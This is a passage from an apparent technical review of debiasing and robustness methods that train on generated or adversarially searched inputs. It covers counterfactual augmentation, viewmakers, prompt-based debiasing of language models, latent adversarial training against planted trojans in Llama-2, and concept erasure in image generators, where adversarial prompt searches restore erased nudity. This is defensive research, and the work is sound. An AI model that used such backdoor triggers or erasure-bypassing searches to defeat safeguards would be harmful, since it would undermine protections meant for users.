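| DualFair's representation | 0.800 | 0.029 | 0.064 |

DualFair cut the group gap by 85% but lost considerable accuracy. Most of that reduction came from matching the two distributions. Removing only the alignment loss, which uses counterfactuals, left the group gap at 0.04, while removing the distribution loss as well raised it to 0.12. The alignment loss mattered more for the counterfactual gap, which was 0.08 without it and 0.06 with it.

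When gender was the attribute, adding the counterfactuals to the predictor's training data gave a smaller counterfactual gap than DualFair on all four classification datasets. Unlike DualFair, this approach requires knowing the task in advance, but it shows that generated counterfactuals can change a predictor's behaviour without changing a representation. DualFair had the best average rank among seven fair-representation methods over six datasets. But on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, its counterfactual gap with race as the attribute was 0.311, compared with 0.061 for a predictor using the original records.

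DualFair's representation of Adult still leaks some gender information, since even a linear probe predicted gender from it with an AUC of 0.61.

It is also unclear which other features of a record should change along with the sensitive one. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, age and relationship status change along with gender. Some such changes are necessary, since a record that lists a man as a husband can't keep that entry when the gender changes to female. But *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) interprets counterfactual fairness in insurance pricing as charging the same price to two customers who differ only in the sensitive feature, which would make the change in age an error.

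*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses a more principled generator. It follows a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, so swapping gender changes only the features that depend on it. The paper also argues that earlier training penalties were proxies for counterfactual fairness, and it uses a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy to enforce the definition directly. It reports a better balance between fairness and accuracy than existing methods on artificial and benchmark data. The graph still has to be right, and people may reasonably disagree about how to draw some links, such as the one between gender and occupation.

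### Letting the classifier choose the variation

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues use a fixed image generator to produce variations and the classifier being trained to choose among them. Their method, AdvMix, uses StyleGAN, which builds a picture from coarse settings *a*, such as pose, and fine settings *b*, which mostly control colouring. They assume that the fine settings never affect the correct label, which is reasonable for detecting a smile but would fail for detecting lipstick.

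1. Find the settings with which StyleGAN reproduces a training photograph.
2. Keep a, and replace b with random fine settings b′.
3. Adjust b′ to raise the current classifier's loss L on the resulting image: b′ ← proj(b′ + α ∂L/∂b′), where α is the step size and proj keeps b′ close to its random starting point.
4. Stop when the classifier gives a wrong answer, or try again from another random b′, up to five starts in all.
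5. Train the classifier on the image found, with the original label.

Because the search depends on the current classifier, these images count as self-generated, even though StyleGAN never changes. A control called RandMix trains with the same generator but picks the fine settings at random instead of searching for them. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the search, which few experiments in this field do.

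In one experiment by Gowal and colleagues, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label during training but was random at test time. They varied how often red digits appeared in StyleGAN's training data, and trained a linear classifier on the variations StyleGAN generated.

| StyleGAN's training digits | Random choice | Choice by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue equally common | 88.6% | 85.1% |
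| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

Random choice worked better than the search when all colours were equally common. When nearly all the digits were red, random choice seldom produced green or blue ones, and the classifier kept relying on colour. The search still found the rare colours because the classifier got them wrong. A search can find only variations that the generator can produce, so this worked only because StyleGAN's training data included a few green and blue digits.

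On celebrity photographs, the search gave higher accuracy than random choice for all four attributes tested, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. For smiles, accuracy was 90.2% with ordinary training, 90.4% with random choice and 92.3% with the search. Changing individual pixels adversarially, within the smaller of two limits tested, raised accuracy on smiles to 91.1% but lowered it on the other three attributes. These figures measure only the classifier's answers, not the information in its representations.

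### Counterfactual images made in advance

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, made all their counterfactuals before training. They wanted to correct CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that people can search for pictures by caption. CLIP strongly associates "flight attendant" with women, even when the pictures show only faces.

Abdel Magid and colleagues use several trained models in sequence. A language model writes captions for about 270 professions without mentioning gender or race, and an image generator makes three images from each caption. A segmentation model then marks the hair, face, arms and legs in each image, and another image model fills the marked areas to make four versions, each showing a different person with the same clothes and surroundings. About 8,300 captions yield roughly 100,000 images of professions, and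 the researchers made a similar number for other subjects.

They then continued CLIP's training on these images, using its usual loss for matching images to captions and an extra loss that pulls together counterfactuals of the same scene. They averaged the new weights with the original ones to limit what the model forgot. For a mid-sized version of CLIP, the table compares the original model with the averaged one. Skew measures how over-represented the most favoured group is among the top 1,000 search results, where 0 means an even mix.

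| | Original CLIP | After training on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gender skew | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Race skew | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct caption search, top five results | 86% | 86% |
| ImageNet object recognition | 68% | 61% |

Both kinds of skew fell substantially, but the seven-point drop on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "similar levels of performance". Using a smaller share of the new weights would shrink both that drop and the reduction in skew.

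The extra loss contributed little. On a second dataset, race skew was 0.41 without it and 0.39 with it. One likely reason is that all the counterfactuals of a scene already share a caption, so the ordinary loss also pulls them together. More data helped more. Gender skew fell from 0.17 to 0.13 as the number of profession images increased from 25,000 to 100,000. The skew figures measure only the ranking of search results, and clothes outside the marked areas can still reveal gender.

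The methods divide the work differently:

| Method | What makes the altered input | What chooses the alteration | Does it adapt during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation (Subramanian and colleagues) | The model in training | A random attribute value | Yes |
| DualFair (Han and colleagues) | A generator trained beforehand | A rule: switch to a different attribute value | No |
| AdvMix (Gowal and colleagues) | A generator trained beforehand | A search on the classifier in training | Yes |
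| Counterfactual image sets (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | Several finished models | Random descriptions of people | No |

Only AdvMix includes a test that changes the choice while keeping the generator fixed. Its results suggest that adaptation matters most when the generator rarely produces the variations the classifier needs. That may be why Abdel Magid and colleagues, who explicitly ask for particular ages, nationalities and skin colours, did well without it.

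*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) generates difficult, informative images during training instead of making a large set and discarding most of it. It reports better results from far fewer images, although it aims to make learning efficient, not to remove an attribute. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) prepares the images separately from training. It finds a text token that describes the part of a picture that determines its label, uses a generator to combine that part with elements from other classes, and retrains the classifier on the resulting images.

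A difficult image is useful only if its label is still correct, and AdvMix assumes that it is. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds a teacher that accepts or rejects each generated counterfactual. The teacher can be a person, a network trained on data without the misleading cue, or a program that checks whether the changes fall on the parts of the image that should determine the label. As a control, another teacher accepts half of the images at random, which separates the benefit of the teacher's judgement from the benefit of having more images.

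*Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) applies similar checks to images of the same person in different cultural settings. An image-editing model combines a person with a setting, and automated filters compare the result with both source images and check that the setting is still recognisable. The pipeline regenerates failed images, first with new random seeds, then with new settings, and discards the whole set if any image still fails. The remaining 59,800 images, in 10,300 sets, are for measuring bias in models that process images and text, not for training them.

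## Searching for the inputs that expose the attribute most

AdvMix searches among the images a trained generator can make. Other methods search for a prompt, a small change to an image, or a change to a hidden state that exposes what the current model relies on, without using a generator to rewrite whole examples. They then train the model on what they find. Some of these searches need no labels for the unwanted attribute, because hiding a cue the model depends on raises its loss. But hiding a useful feature raises the loss too, so these searches can't separate unwanted cues from useful features.

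### A lens that hides shortcuts

Image encoders often learn from unlabelled photographs by solving a pretext task, a puzzle whose answer comes from the picture itself, such as working out how far it has been rotated. An encoder may solve the puzzle with a shortcut, for example by checking which way up a logo is, and learn little about the rest of the picture. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, therefore place a second network, which they call a lens, in front of the encoder. The lens turns each picture x into a slightly altered picture x̃, and the encoder has to solve the puzzle from x̃. The encoder trains to lower the pretext loss L_task, while the lens trains to lower

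L_lens = −L_task + λ · Σ ‖x − x̃‖².

The first term trains the lens to make the puzzle harder, and the second limits how much the lens changes the picture. For puzzles with a fixed set of answers, Minderer and colleagues also tried pushing the encoder towards the answer to which it assigns the lowest probability. Like an adversarial classifier, the lens is a second network trained against the encoder, but it alters the input instead of predicting an attribute from R.

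The second term is why the lens tends to remove shortcuts. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a logo covers 50 pixels and the animal in the photograph covers 5,000. Changing every pixel of the logo by 0.5 adds 12.5λ to the loss, while doing the same to the animal adds 1,250λ. If both changes would make the puzzle equally hard, the lens removes the logo. Hiding an attribute that affects the whole picture, such as the gender of a person who fills the frame, would add far more to the loss.

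*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes the lens as painting over local shortcuts such as logos, and says the approach works only for self-supervised learning. One likely reason is that when people supply the labels, the feature that is easiest to hide may be the one the classifier should use.

The lens changes along with the encoder. Once the encoder stops using the logo, hiding the logo no longer raises the loss, so the lens may leave it visible and hide something else. The encoder could then start using the logo again, a problem also known from adversarial classifiers.

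### Bounded alterations made against the encoder

Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, use a similar opponent for contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to match altered copies of the same input. Each copy is called a view. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the representations of views i and j, and τ is a constant, the loss for a matching pair is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ)].

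The contrastive loss is low when two views of the same picture have similar representations and views of different pictures have dissimilar ones. Engineers usually write the alterations that produce these views by hand, with rules for cropping, blurring or changing colours, but a viewmaker learns them.

1. The viewmaker V takes a picture X and some random noise δ, and outputs a perturbation P = V(X, δ).
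2. A scaling step sets the total size of the perturbation: P ← (εn/‖P‖₁) · P. Here n is the number of values in the picture and ‖P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in P.
3. The view is X + P, with any pixel values outside the permitted range cut back to it. A second draw of δ gives the second view.
4. The encoder E takes a training step to lower the average loss ℒ, and the viewmaker takes one to raise it.

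With P₁ and P₂ for the two scaled perturbations, the objective is

max over V, min over E of ℒ(E(X + P₁), E(X + P₂)).

ε is the distortion budget. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so ε = 0.05 allows a total change of about 154. The viewmaker can change every value by 0.05, or a tenth of them by 0.5. The noise makes the viewmaker perturb the picture differently each time, so different views of one picture can lose different features.

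The table compares viewmakers with the best hand-designed alterations that Tamkin and colleagues tested. Each figure is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen representation.

| Data | What the classifier predicts | Hand-designed alterations | Viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Object | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Speech | Spoken digit | 63.9% | 93.3% |
| Speech | Spoken command | 31.9% | 47.4% |
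| Speech | Speaker, in the collection used for training | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Speech | Speaker, in another collection | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Wearable sensors | Physical activity | 74.6% | 91.3% |

Viewmakers helped most where people had spent the least time refining the rules. On photographs they came close to a carefully tuned set of rules, even though a bounded perturbation can't crop a picture. Random noise with the same budget gave only 52.0% on CIFAR-10, so the strength of the alteration doesn't explain the result. On the sensor data, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 91.3% as the budget ε increased from 0.02 to 0.5, then fell to 9.1% at ε = 2.

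These linear classifiers are also probes, so the two speaker rows show how much information about the voice remained. The viewmaker lowered speaker accuracy on the training collection but raised it on the other one, so it did not remove voice information in general. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that background noise or the type of microphone made speakers in the first collection artificially easy to identify, and that the viewmaker may have hidden those cues. If so, it removed a shortcut for identifying speakers, but a speaker accuracy of 88.3% still means that a lot of information leaked.

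*Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (Bayrooti, Goodman and Tamkin, 2023) found the same pattern in satellite images. Viewmakers beat cropping and flipping on all four sets of images that had more colour bands than red, green and blue. For example, accuracy at recognising land use rose from 90.9% to 96.4%. On ordinary colour satellite images, the standard rules did better, with 76.1% against 67.6%.

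A variant called Divmaker is trained to make two views that resemble the original but differ from each other, as measured by their representations. It isn't trained to raise the encoder's loss. It reached 95.7% on land use and 71.7% on the colour images, so much of the benefit may come from varied alterations rather than especially hard ones. Divmaker's views still depend on the current encoder, so its success doesn't show whether the alterations need to keep changing. Freezing a viewmaker partway through training while the encoder continued to learn would test that.

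### When the search hides wanted features

A viewmaker hides whatever helps the encoder match two views, and that can include the information a later task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Feature Dropout* by adding a second feature to each input. They overlaid digits, letters or shapes on CIFAR-10 photographs and added background noise to recordings of spoken digits. The viewmakers drew extra strokes on the digits, put squares around the shapes and disturbed the frequencies that carried the speech.

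One might expect the encoder to lose these features, but it usually learned them better.

| Training data | Classifier predicts | Hand-designed alterations | Viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with digits | Object in photograph | 58.8% | 69.3% |
| Photographs with digits | Digit | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Photographs with letters | Object in photograph | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| Photographs with letters | Letter | 94.1% | 96.9% |
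| Speech with background noise | Spoken digit | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Speech with background noise | Type of noise | 47.2% | 97.0% |

(The last two figures for hand-designed alterations come from different sets of rules.)

The alterations hid the added feature only some of the time. When Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues altered images 1,200 times, the probability of the correct added object fell into two clusters, one where the alteration had destroyed the object and one where the object had survived. The encoder had to match the views by something else when the digit was hidden, but could still learn from the digit when it was visible.

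They support this explanation with an analysis of a simple linear model. Let a be the value of feature k in one view. Its value in the other view is

b = α_k · a + √(1 − α_k²) · ξ,

where ξ is random noise and α_k, between 0 and 1, sets how well the two views agree. An encoder that learns an easy feature quickly can be slow to learn the others, and adding noise to the easy feature, which lowers its α, can speed up their learning.

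The important case for erasure is α_k = 0, where the feature in one view gives no information about the feature in the other, so matching the views does not reward the encoder for keeping it. An alteration that hides the feature in only some views leaves α_k above zero, which is useful for learning many features but is a poor way to remove one. Giving every copy of a voice a new random pitch brings α_k closer to zero for pitch.

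Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, restrict the search so that it keeps the features needed for a known task. They treat an input X as a function of its label Y and a nuisance N, which covers everything about the input that is independent of the label. Ideally, the altered input X′ keeps all the information about Y and as little as possible about N. Since N is unobserved, they instead solve

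minimise I(X′; X) subject to I(X′; Y) = I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. They split I(X′; X) into I(X′; N) + I(X′; Y). The constraint fixes the second part, so lowering the total lowers the first.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so their method, LP-A3, uses the model being trained to approximate both. It changes an input by gradient steps, moving the input's middle-layer representation as far as possible from the original's while the model's prediction still preserves the label. The model then trains on the result. The method needs no separate network to make the alterations, and it saves computation by searching only on the examples that a selection rule identifies as most informative. Yang and colleagues report gains in supervised learning, in learning from few or unreliable labels, and on medical images, where the usual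 alterations can lower accuracy.

The constraint can hinder debiasing, because the model that checks whether the label has survived may itself rely on the unwanted cue. If a model recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, replacing the water with trees would change its prediction, so the constraint would reject the alteration most useful for debiasing. AdvMix avoids this problem because it assumes that the label survives and searches for pictures the classifier gets wrong. The theory behind LP-A3 doesn't cover this case, because if most waterbirds in the data are on water, the background isn't independent of the label and can't simply count as part of N.

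### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation is a simple fixed baseline for language models. Someone writes a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". A program then copies each sentence in a collection with the listed words swapped, and the model trains on both versions. A model trained on both "he worked as a surgeon" and "she worked as a surgeon" should learn that the pronoun doesn't predict the job.

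The program can swap only the words on its list, and it must also account for grammar, since "her" should sometimes become "his" and sometimes "him". Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* that changing a noun's gender in French means changing articles and adjectives too. Race is harder still, because "black" and "white" often don't refer to people. Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) suggest in *Auto-Debias* that this ambiguity makes swapping less effective for race.

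### Searching for prompts that separate the groups

Guo, Yang and Abbasi search the model for prompts that reveal a difference between groups, then train the model to remove it. They use BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, language encoders that learn by filling in blanks. Each prompt has a word for a group, a few other words and a blank, for example "she has a job as ___". The search compares the model's probabilities for stereotyped words, such as "manager" and "receptionist", when only the group word changes.

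The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For m groups with completion probabilities p₁ to p_m and average p̄,

JSD = (1/m) · Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log [p(v)/q(v)].

Suppose the only possible completions are "manager" and "receptionist". If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 after "he" but 0.2 and 0.8 after "she", the average is 0.5 for each and the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The divergence would be zero if the pronoun made no difference, and 1 bit if "he" always led to one job and "she" always led to the other.

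1. Take 5,000 common words. Put each between the group word and the blank, and compute the divergence.
2. Keep the 100 words with the highest scores.
3. Add each of the 5,000 words to each of the 100 prompts, score the 500,000 results and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until the prompts are five words long, which gives 500 prompts over all lengths.
5. Fine-tune the model for one pass to lower the average divergence on these prompts.

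This procedure, called beam search, checks only extensions of the best shorter prompts, so it may miss a phrase whose first word reveals little about the attribute by itself. The prompts it finds are mostly ungrammatical. One for BERT is "united former feature right and", though others contain words such as "professional" and "political".

Guo and colleagues measured bias in two ways. SEAT compares the representations of simple sentences to test, for instance, whether male names lie closer to career words and female names closer to family words. Its score is an effect size, where zero means no difference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability, which is ideally 50% of the time. The table gives their results for gender.

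| Model | SEAT, original | SEAT, word swaps | SEAT, Auto-Debias | CrowS-Pairs, original | CrowS-Pairs, Auto-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| ALBERT | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | – | 0.20 | 55.0% | 49.8% |

Auto-Debias did better than word swapping on the two models for which Guo and colleagues had figures for both methods. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input source. Another team released the word-swapping models, which used swapping during their original training, while Auto-Debias fine-tuned models that were already trained and used a different loss. A closer control would fine-tune on the same number of random prompts with the same loss.

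For race, the average SEAT score fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for BERT and from 0.46 to 0.17 for ALBERT, but one of BERT's five subtests got worse. Most scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, changed by 0.02 or less, but RoBERTa's score for judging grammar fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and ALBERT's score on WNLI fell from 0.55 to 0.47. With more prompts or longer training, Guo and colleagues could bring SEAT scores very close to zero, but this weakened the models' language ability.

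All 500 prompts come from a search of the original model. Fine-tuning lowers the divergence on them, and a prompt that no longer separates the groups has little further effect on training. The model may also start to treat the groups differently on other prompts, which the search can't detect because it has already finished. Adversarial training, to which Guo and colleagues compare their method, normally repeats the search as the model changes, as do some methods that erase concepts from image generators. Searching the fine-tuned BERT again and comparing the highest divergences with those from the first search would show how much bias the first 500 prompts had missed.

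In *General Phrase Debiaser*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the search to stereotypes longer than one word, such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art". They took career phrases from earlier work. For mathematics, science and art, they collected phrases from Wikipedia links and used the model's own representations to pick the relevant ones. Each prompt had as many blanks as the phrase needed. The SEAT score for gender fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for BERT and from 0.79 to 0.52 for DistilBERT, a smaller model. Like Auto-Debias, the method finishes its search before fine-tuning starts.

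### Associations supplied by the model

Auto-Debias needs people to supply lists of group words and stereotypes. In August 2026, Lan and colleagues presented HEIMAT, which gets its group words from the model being debiased.

1. DeepSeek, a separate language model, writes 20,000 prompts from six templates. One describes a person who has driven lorries for twenty years and whose gender is "widely described as" a blank.
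2. The model being debiased fills in the blank, and HEIMAT keeps its five most probable words.
3. Seven further templates ask the same model for related words, for example the opposite of "man".
4. HEIMAT puts each of these words into the same sentence and blanks out the detail that varies, such as the job. The sentences in a set then differ only in the group they mention.
5. Fine-tuning lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the sentences in a set, this time over its whole vocabulary.

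HEIMAT uses an outside model to write the situations and the current model to name the groups it associates with them. It takes the current model's most likely answers instead of searching for the prompts with the largest divergence, so it runs much faster. Lan and colleagues report half an hour for HEIMAT and 20 hours for Auto-Debias.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | GLUE average |
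|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0% → 50.0% | 58.1% → 47.5% | 79.2 → 79.1 |
| Llama-2 | 60.3% → 54.1% | 67.6% → 55.6% | 52.3 → 52.0 |
| GPT-2 | 56.9% → 52.5% | 59.7% → 53.3% | 73.2 → 72.7 |

BERT's SEAT scores also fell, from 0.62 to 0.18 for gender and from 0.72 to 0.24 for race. These are large reductions with almost no loss on language tasks, but the models are old and small by 2026 standards.

Lan and colleagues trained only on gender and race, and say that the improvement partly carried over to other kinds of bias. For BERT, the religion score moved closer to 50%, from 71.4% to 43.8%, but the age score moved further away, from 55.2% to 63.2%. In CamemBERT, a French model, even the race score moved further from 50%, from 53.0% to 41.7%. The text itself may also change little. In one example, Llama-2 continued a sentence about a Black man by describing a police officer killing him. After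 debiasing, the continuation described the man having an accident and falling into a coma.

The number of prompts made a large difference. On the full CrowS-Pairs dataset, BERT scored 60.5% before debiasing, 57.6% after training on 5,000 prompts and 51.9% after 20,000. Wide coverage may therefore matter as much as finding the worst cases. Like the other two methods, HEIMAT collects the model's associations before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't target any that appear or grow stronger later.

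Bias scores also differ between papers. For BERT after Auto-Debias, Guo and colleagues report a SEAT gender score of 0.14, Shi and colleagues report 0.20, and Lan and colleagues report 0.67. Lan and colleagues evidently ran the test differently, because they give the original BERT a score of 0.62, while the other two papers give 0.35. But in their test Auto-Debias made BERT slightly worse, which a different scale alone doesn't explain.

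### What the bias scores leave out

Neither SEAT nor CrowS-Pairs measures whether information has been erased. For example, a model can score 50% on CrowS-Pairs by strongly preferring the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the other sentence in the rest, and all of those preferences could depend on gender.

Like a probe, SEAT works from representations, but it measures only how closely two sets of words are associated. Suppose the first number in a representation encodes gender and the second encodes career or family. Male names lie at (1, 0), female names at (−1, 0), career words at (0, 1) and family words at (0, −1). Every name has a cosine similarity of zero with every career and family word, so SEAT measures no association, even though a linear probe could predict gender perfectly from the first number.

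The training losses don't require erasure either. Auto-Debias only makes the probabilities of certain words at the blank equal across groups. HEIMAT's loss is stricter, because matching the probability of every word in a large vocabulary across groups requires nearly the same final hidden state at the blank for each group. But this applies only at that position and in those sentences. The hidden state at the word "she" can still encode gender, and usually should, since the model needs it to choose later pronouns.

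None of the three papers on prompt-based debiasing trains a probe for gender or race. Debiasing can improve a model's outputs without making gender harder to extract, so their scores are at best evidence that the models ignore these attributes.

### Searching the hidden states

Text is awkward to search because it can change only one whole word or word piece at a time, which rules out small gradient steps. Hidden states don't have this problem. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into earlier layers f and later layers g, and alter the hidden state between them. They train the model's weights θ on

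min over θ of Σ_i max over δ_i of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

For each example, gradient steps find the change δ_i that raises the loss most within the limit, and the model then learns to give the correct answer y_i despite this change. Casper and colleagues also keep each altered value within the range found in the current batch, so the search doesn't move the hidden state too far from normal. Earlier researchers had used the technique to protect image models against small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues wanted to know whether it could fix faults that the developers hadn't found.

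They planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a particular wrong response, in an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7b-chat. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data in three ways: with adversarial changes to a hidden layer, with adversarial changes to the input (for text, the vectors that represent the words) and with random changes to a hidden layer.

For images, the hidden-state search gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and resistance, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. For text classification, it did best where the two goals were most evenly balanced. For Llama-2, it removed trojans better than the input search on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same. The random changes also did worse in most tests, so the search itself seems to help, not just the disturbance.

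Unlike the prompt methods, this method repeats its search throughout training, so the changes fit the current model. But it searches for any change that raises the loss, rather than targeting a particular attribute. Because it alters the state after f has computed it, the training mainly teaches g to tolerate the change, which is closer to ignoring the unwanted information than to erasing it. The tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the trigger could still be read from the hidden states.

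Casper and colleagues proposed, as a next step, a targeted version in which the search tries to make the model produce a specific harmful output and training teaches the model never to produce it. This would be closer to removing a chosen attribute. Two of their findings would still matter. They chose the layer by hand after preliminary trials, in which altering a poorly chosen layer gave worse results than altering the input. In some runs with Llama-2, all three kinds of fine-tuning also made a trojan more entrenched.

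## Erasing concepts from image generators with prompts found on the current model

Auto-Debias and HEIMAT collect their prompts once, before fine-tuning starts. Several methods for image generators search for prompts again after the model has changed. These methods try to stop a text-to-image model from producing a named concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style, without making its other pictures worse. Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator whose weights anyone can download. Filtering its pictures after they are generated offers little protection, because a user who has the code can switch the filter off.

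### Erasure from a fixed prompt

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt c into vectors, and a second network, here called the picture network, uses them to predict the noise in the unfinished picture x_t. Write ε₀(x_t | c) for the original model's prediction with the prompt and ε₀(x_t | ∅) for its prediction with an empty one. The prompt's contribution is the difference

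d(c) = ε₀(x_t | c) − ε₀(x_t | ∅).

Image generators normally amplify the difference between their predictions with and without the prompt, to make the picture fit the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduces ESD, a method that reverses this difference to erase a concept. It needs only the concept's name.

1. Have the model being fine-tuned produce an unfinished picture x_t, with the concept's name as the prompt.
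2. Run a frozen copy of the original model on x_t twice, with the name and with an empty prompt.
3. Compute the target ε₀(x_t | ∅) − η · d(c), where η sets the strength of the erasure.
4. Adjust the model so that its own prediction for the name moves towards the target.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one value in the picture with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". The difference is 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the name steers the picture away from Van Gogh's style.

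The target comes from dividing each picture's original probability by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is how strongly the original model associates picture x with the concept c. Suppose two pictures start out equally probable, but the model associates one with the concept ten times as strongly. With η = 1, that picture should become one tenth as probable as the other.

ESD uses a fixed prompt, but the current model generates the partly denoised images it trains on. The training target comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the current model can't drift by learning to reproduce its own errors.

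Gandikota and colleagues found that which weights to tune depends on the concept being erased. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the image network reads the prompt. It suits erasing an artist's style because it leaves other styles mostly alone. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) report 743 detections of nudity for the original model, 315 for ESD-x and 123 for ESD-u on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

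Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not get around the erasure even if they had the model's weights. Later tests contradicted this.

### One round of search and erasure

ESD trains the model's response to only one phrase, so other inputs may still produce the same pictures. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tried adding a fixed set of synonyms to the training prompts for the concept "church", but a search still found an input that made the model produce churches. They therefore choose what to train on next by searching for inputs that still produce the concept in the erased model. One round of their first stage works as follows.

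1. Fine-tune the current model away from the concept, much as in ESD, with a frozen copy of the current model as the teacher.
2. Freeze the result and search for an input that makes it produce the concept again.
3. Add that input to the list of prompts to erase, and begin the next round from the model that step 1 produced.

Each search has to use the current model because an input found in the first round may stop working after the second erasure. The next search then has to find a different one.

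RECE does something similar without gradient training. It builds on UCE, an earlier method that solves a least-squares problem to get new weights for the layers that process the prompt. RECE also uses a formula to find inputs that bring the concept back, then edits the weights again to cover those inputs. Gong, Chen and colleagues report in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the whole procedure takes three seconds. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes a setup that runs RECE for three rounds.

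Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, first used found prompts directly in ESD. The erasure loss stayed the same, so this is close to a controlled comparison of fixed and self-generated inputs. A search for new wordings brought nudity back in 73.24% of cases when ESD was trained with the fixed prompt, and in 43.48% when it was trained with found prompts. The paper's text describes this as a reduction of about 20%, but the drop is about 30 percentage points.

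The pictures got much worse, however. FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of a reference set, rose from 18.18 to 26.48 (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues' full method, AdvUnlearn, therefore adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · average of ‖ε_θ(x_t | r) − ε₀(x_t | r)‖².

Here θ is the current weights, c* is the prompt found on the current model, r is an ordinary prompt from a separate list, and γ is a weighting coefficient. The second term penalises departures from the original model on prompts unrelated to the concept.

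AdvUnlearn also updates the text encoder instead of the image network. Zhang and colleagues found that this gave better resistance to adversarial prompts and better images, and that the retrained encoder could be used in other generators without further training.

### The comparison in *BARRIER*

Miksa and colleagues compare how well these methods erase nudity, using three recovery tests. Two search for new wordings of a prompt, one with access to the model and one without. The third searches among word vectors, a much larger space because it includes points that match no written word. The first four columns give the percentage of cases in which a detector found nudity. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better.

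| Method | No search | Wording, with access | Wording, without access | Word vectors | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 15.84 | 29.27 |
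| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 | 16.61 | 30.39 |

The third search brought nudity back in 86.31% of cases with ESD, not far below the original model's 94.73%. Without a search, ESD looks almost as good as the other methods, so the figure measured without a search is a poor measure of erasure.

Training on found inputs helped greatly against searches of the same kind. AdvUnlearn looks for new wordings during training, and the searches in both wording tests then nearly always failed. RECE builds on UCE, so the fair comparison is between those two, and RECE lowered the three rates by 17, 26 and 24 points. Its figures still seem less impressive than AdvUnlearn's, and it did worse than ESD on the first test.

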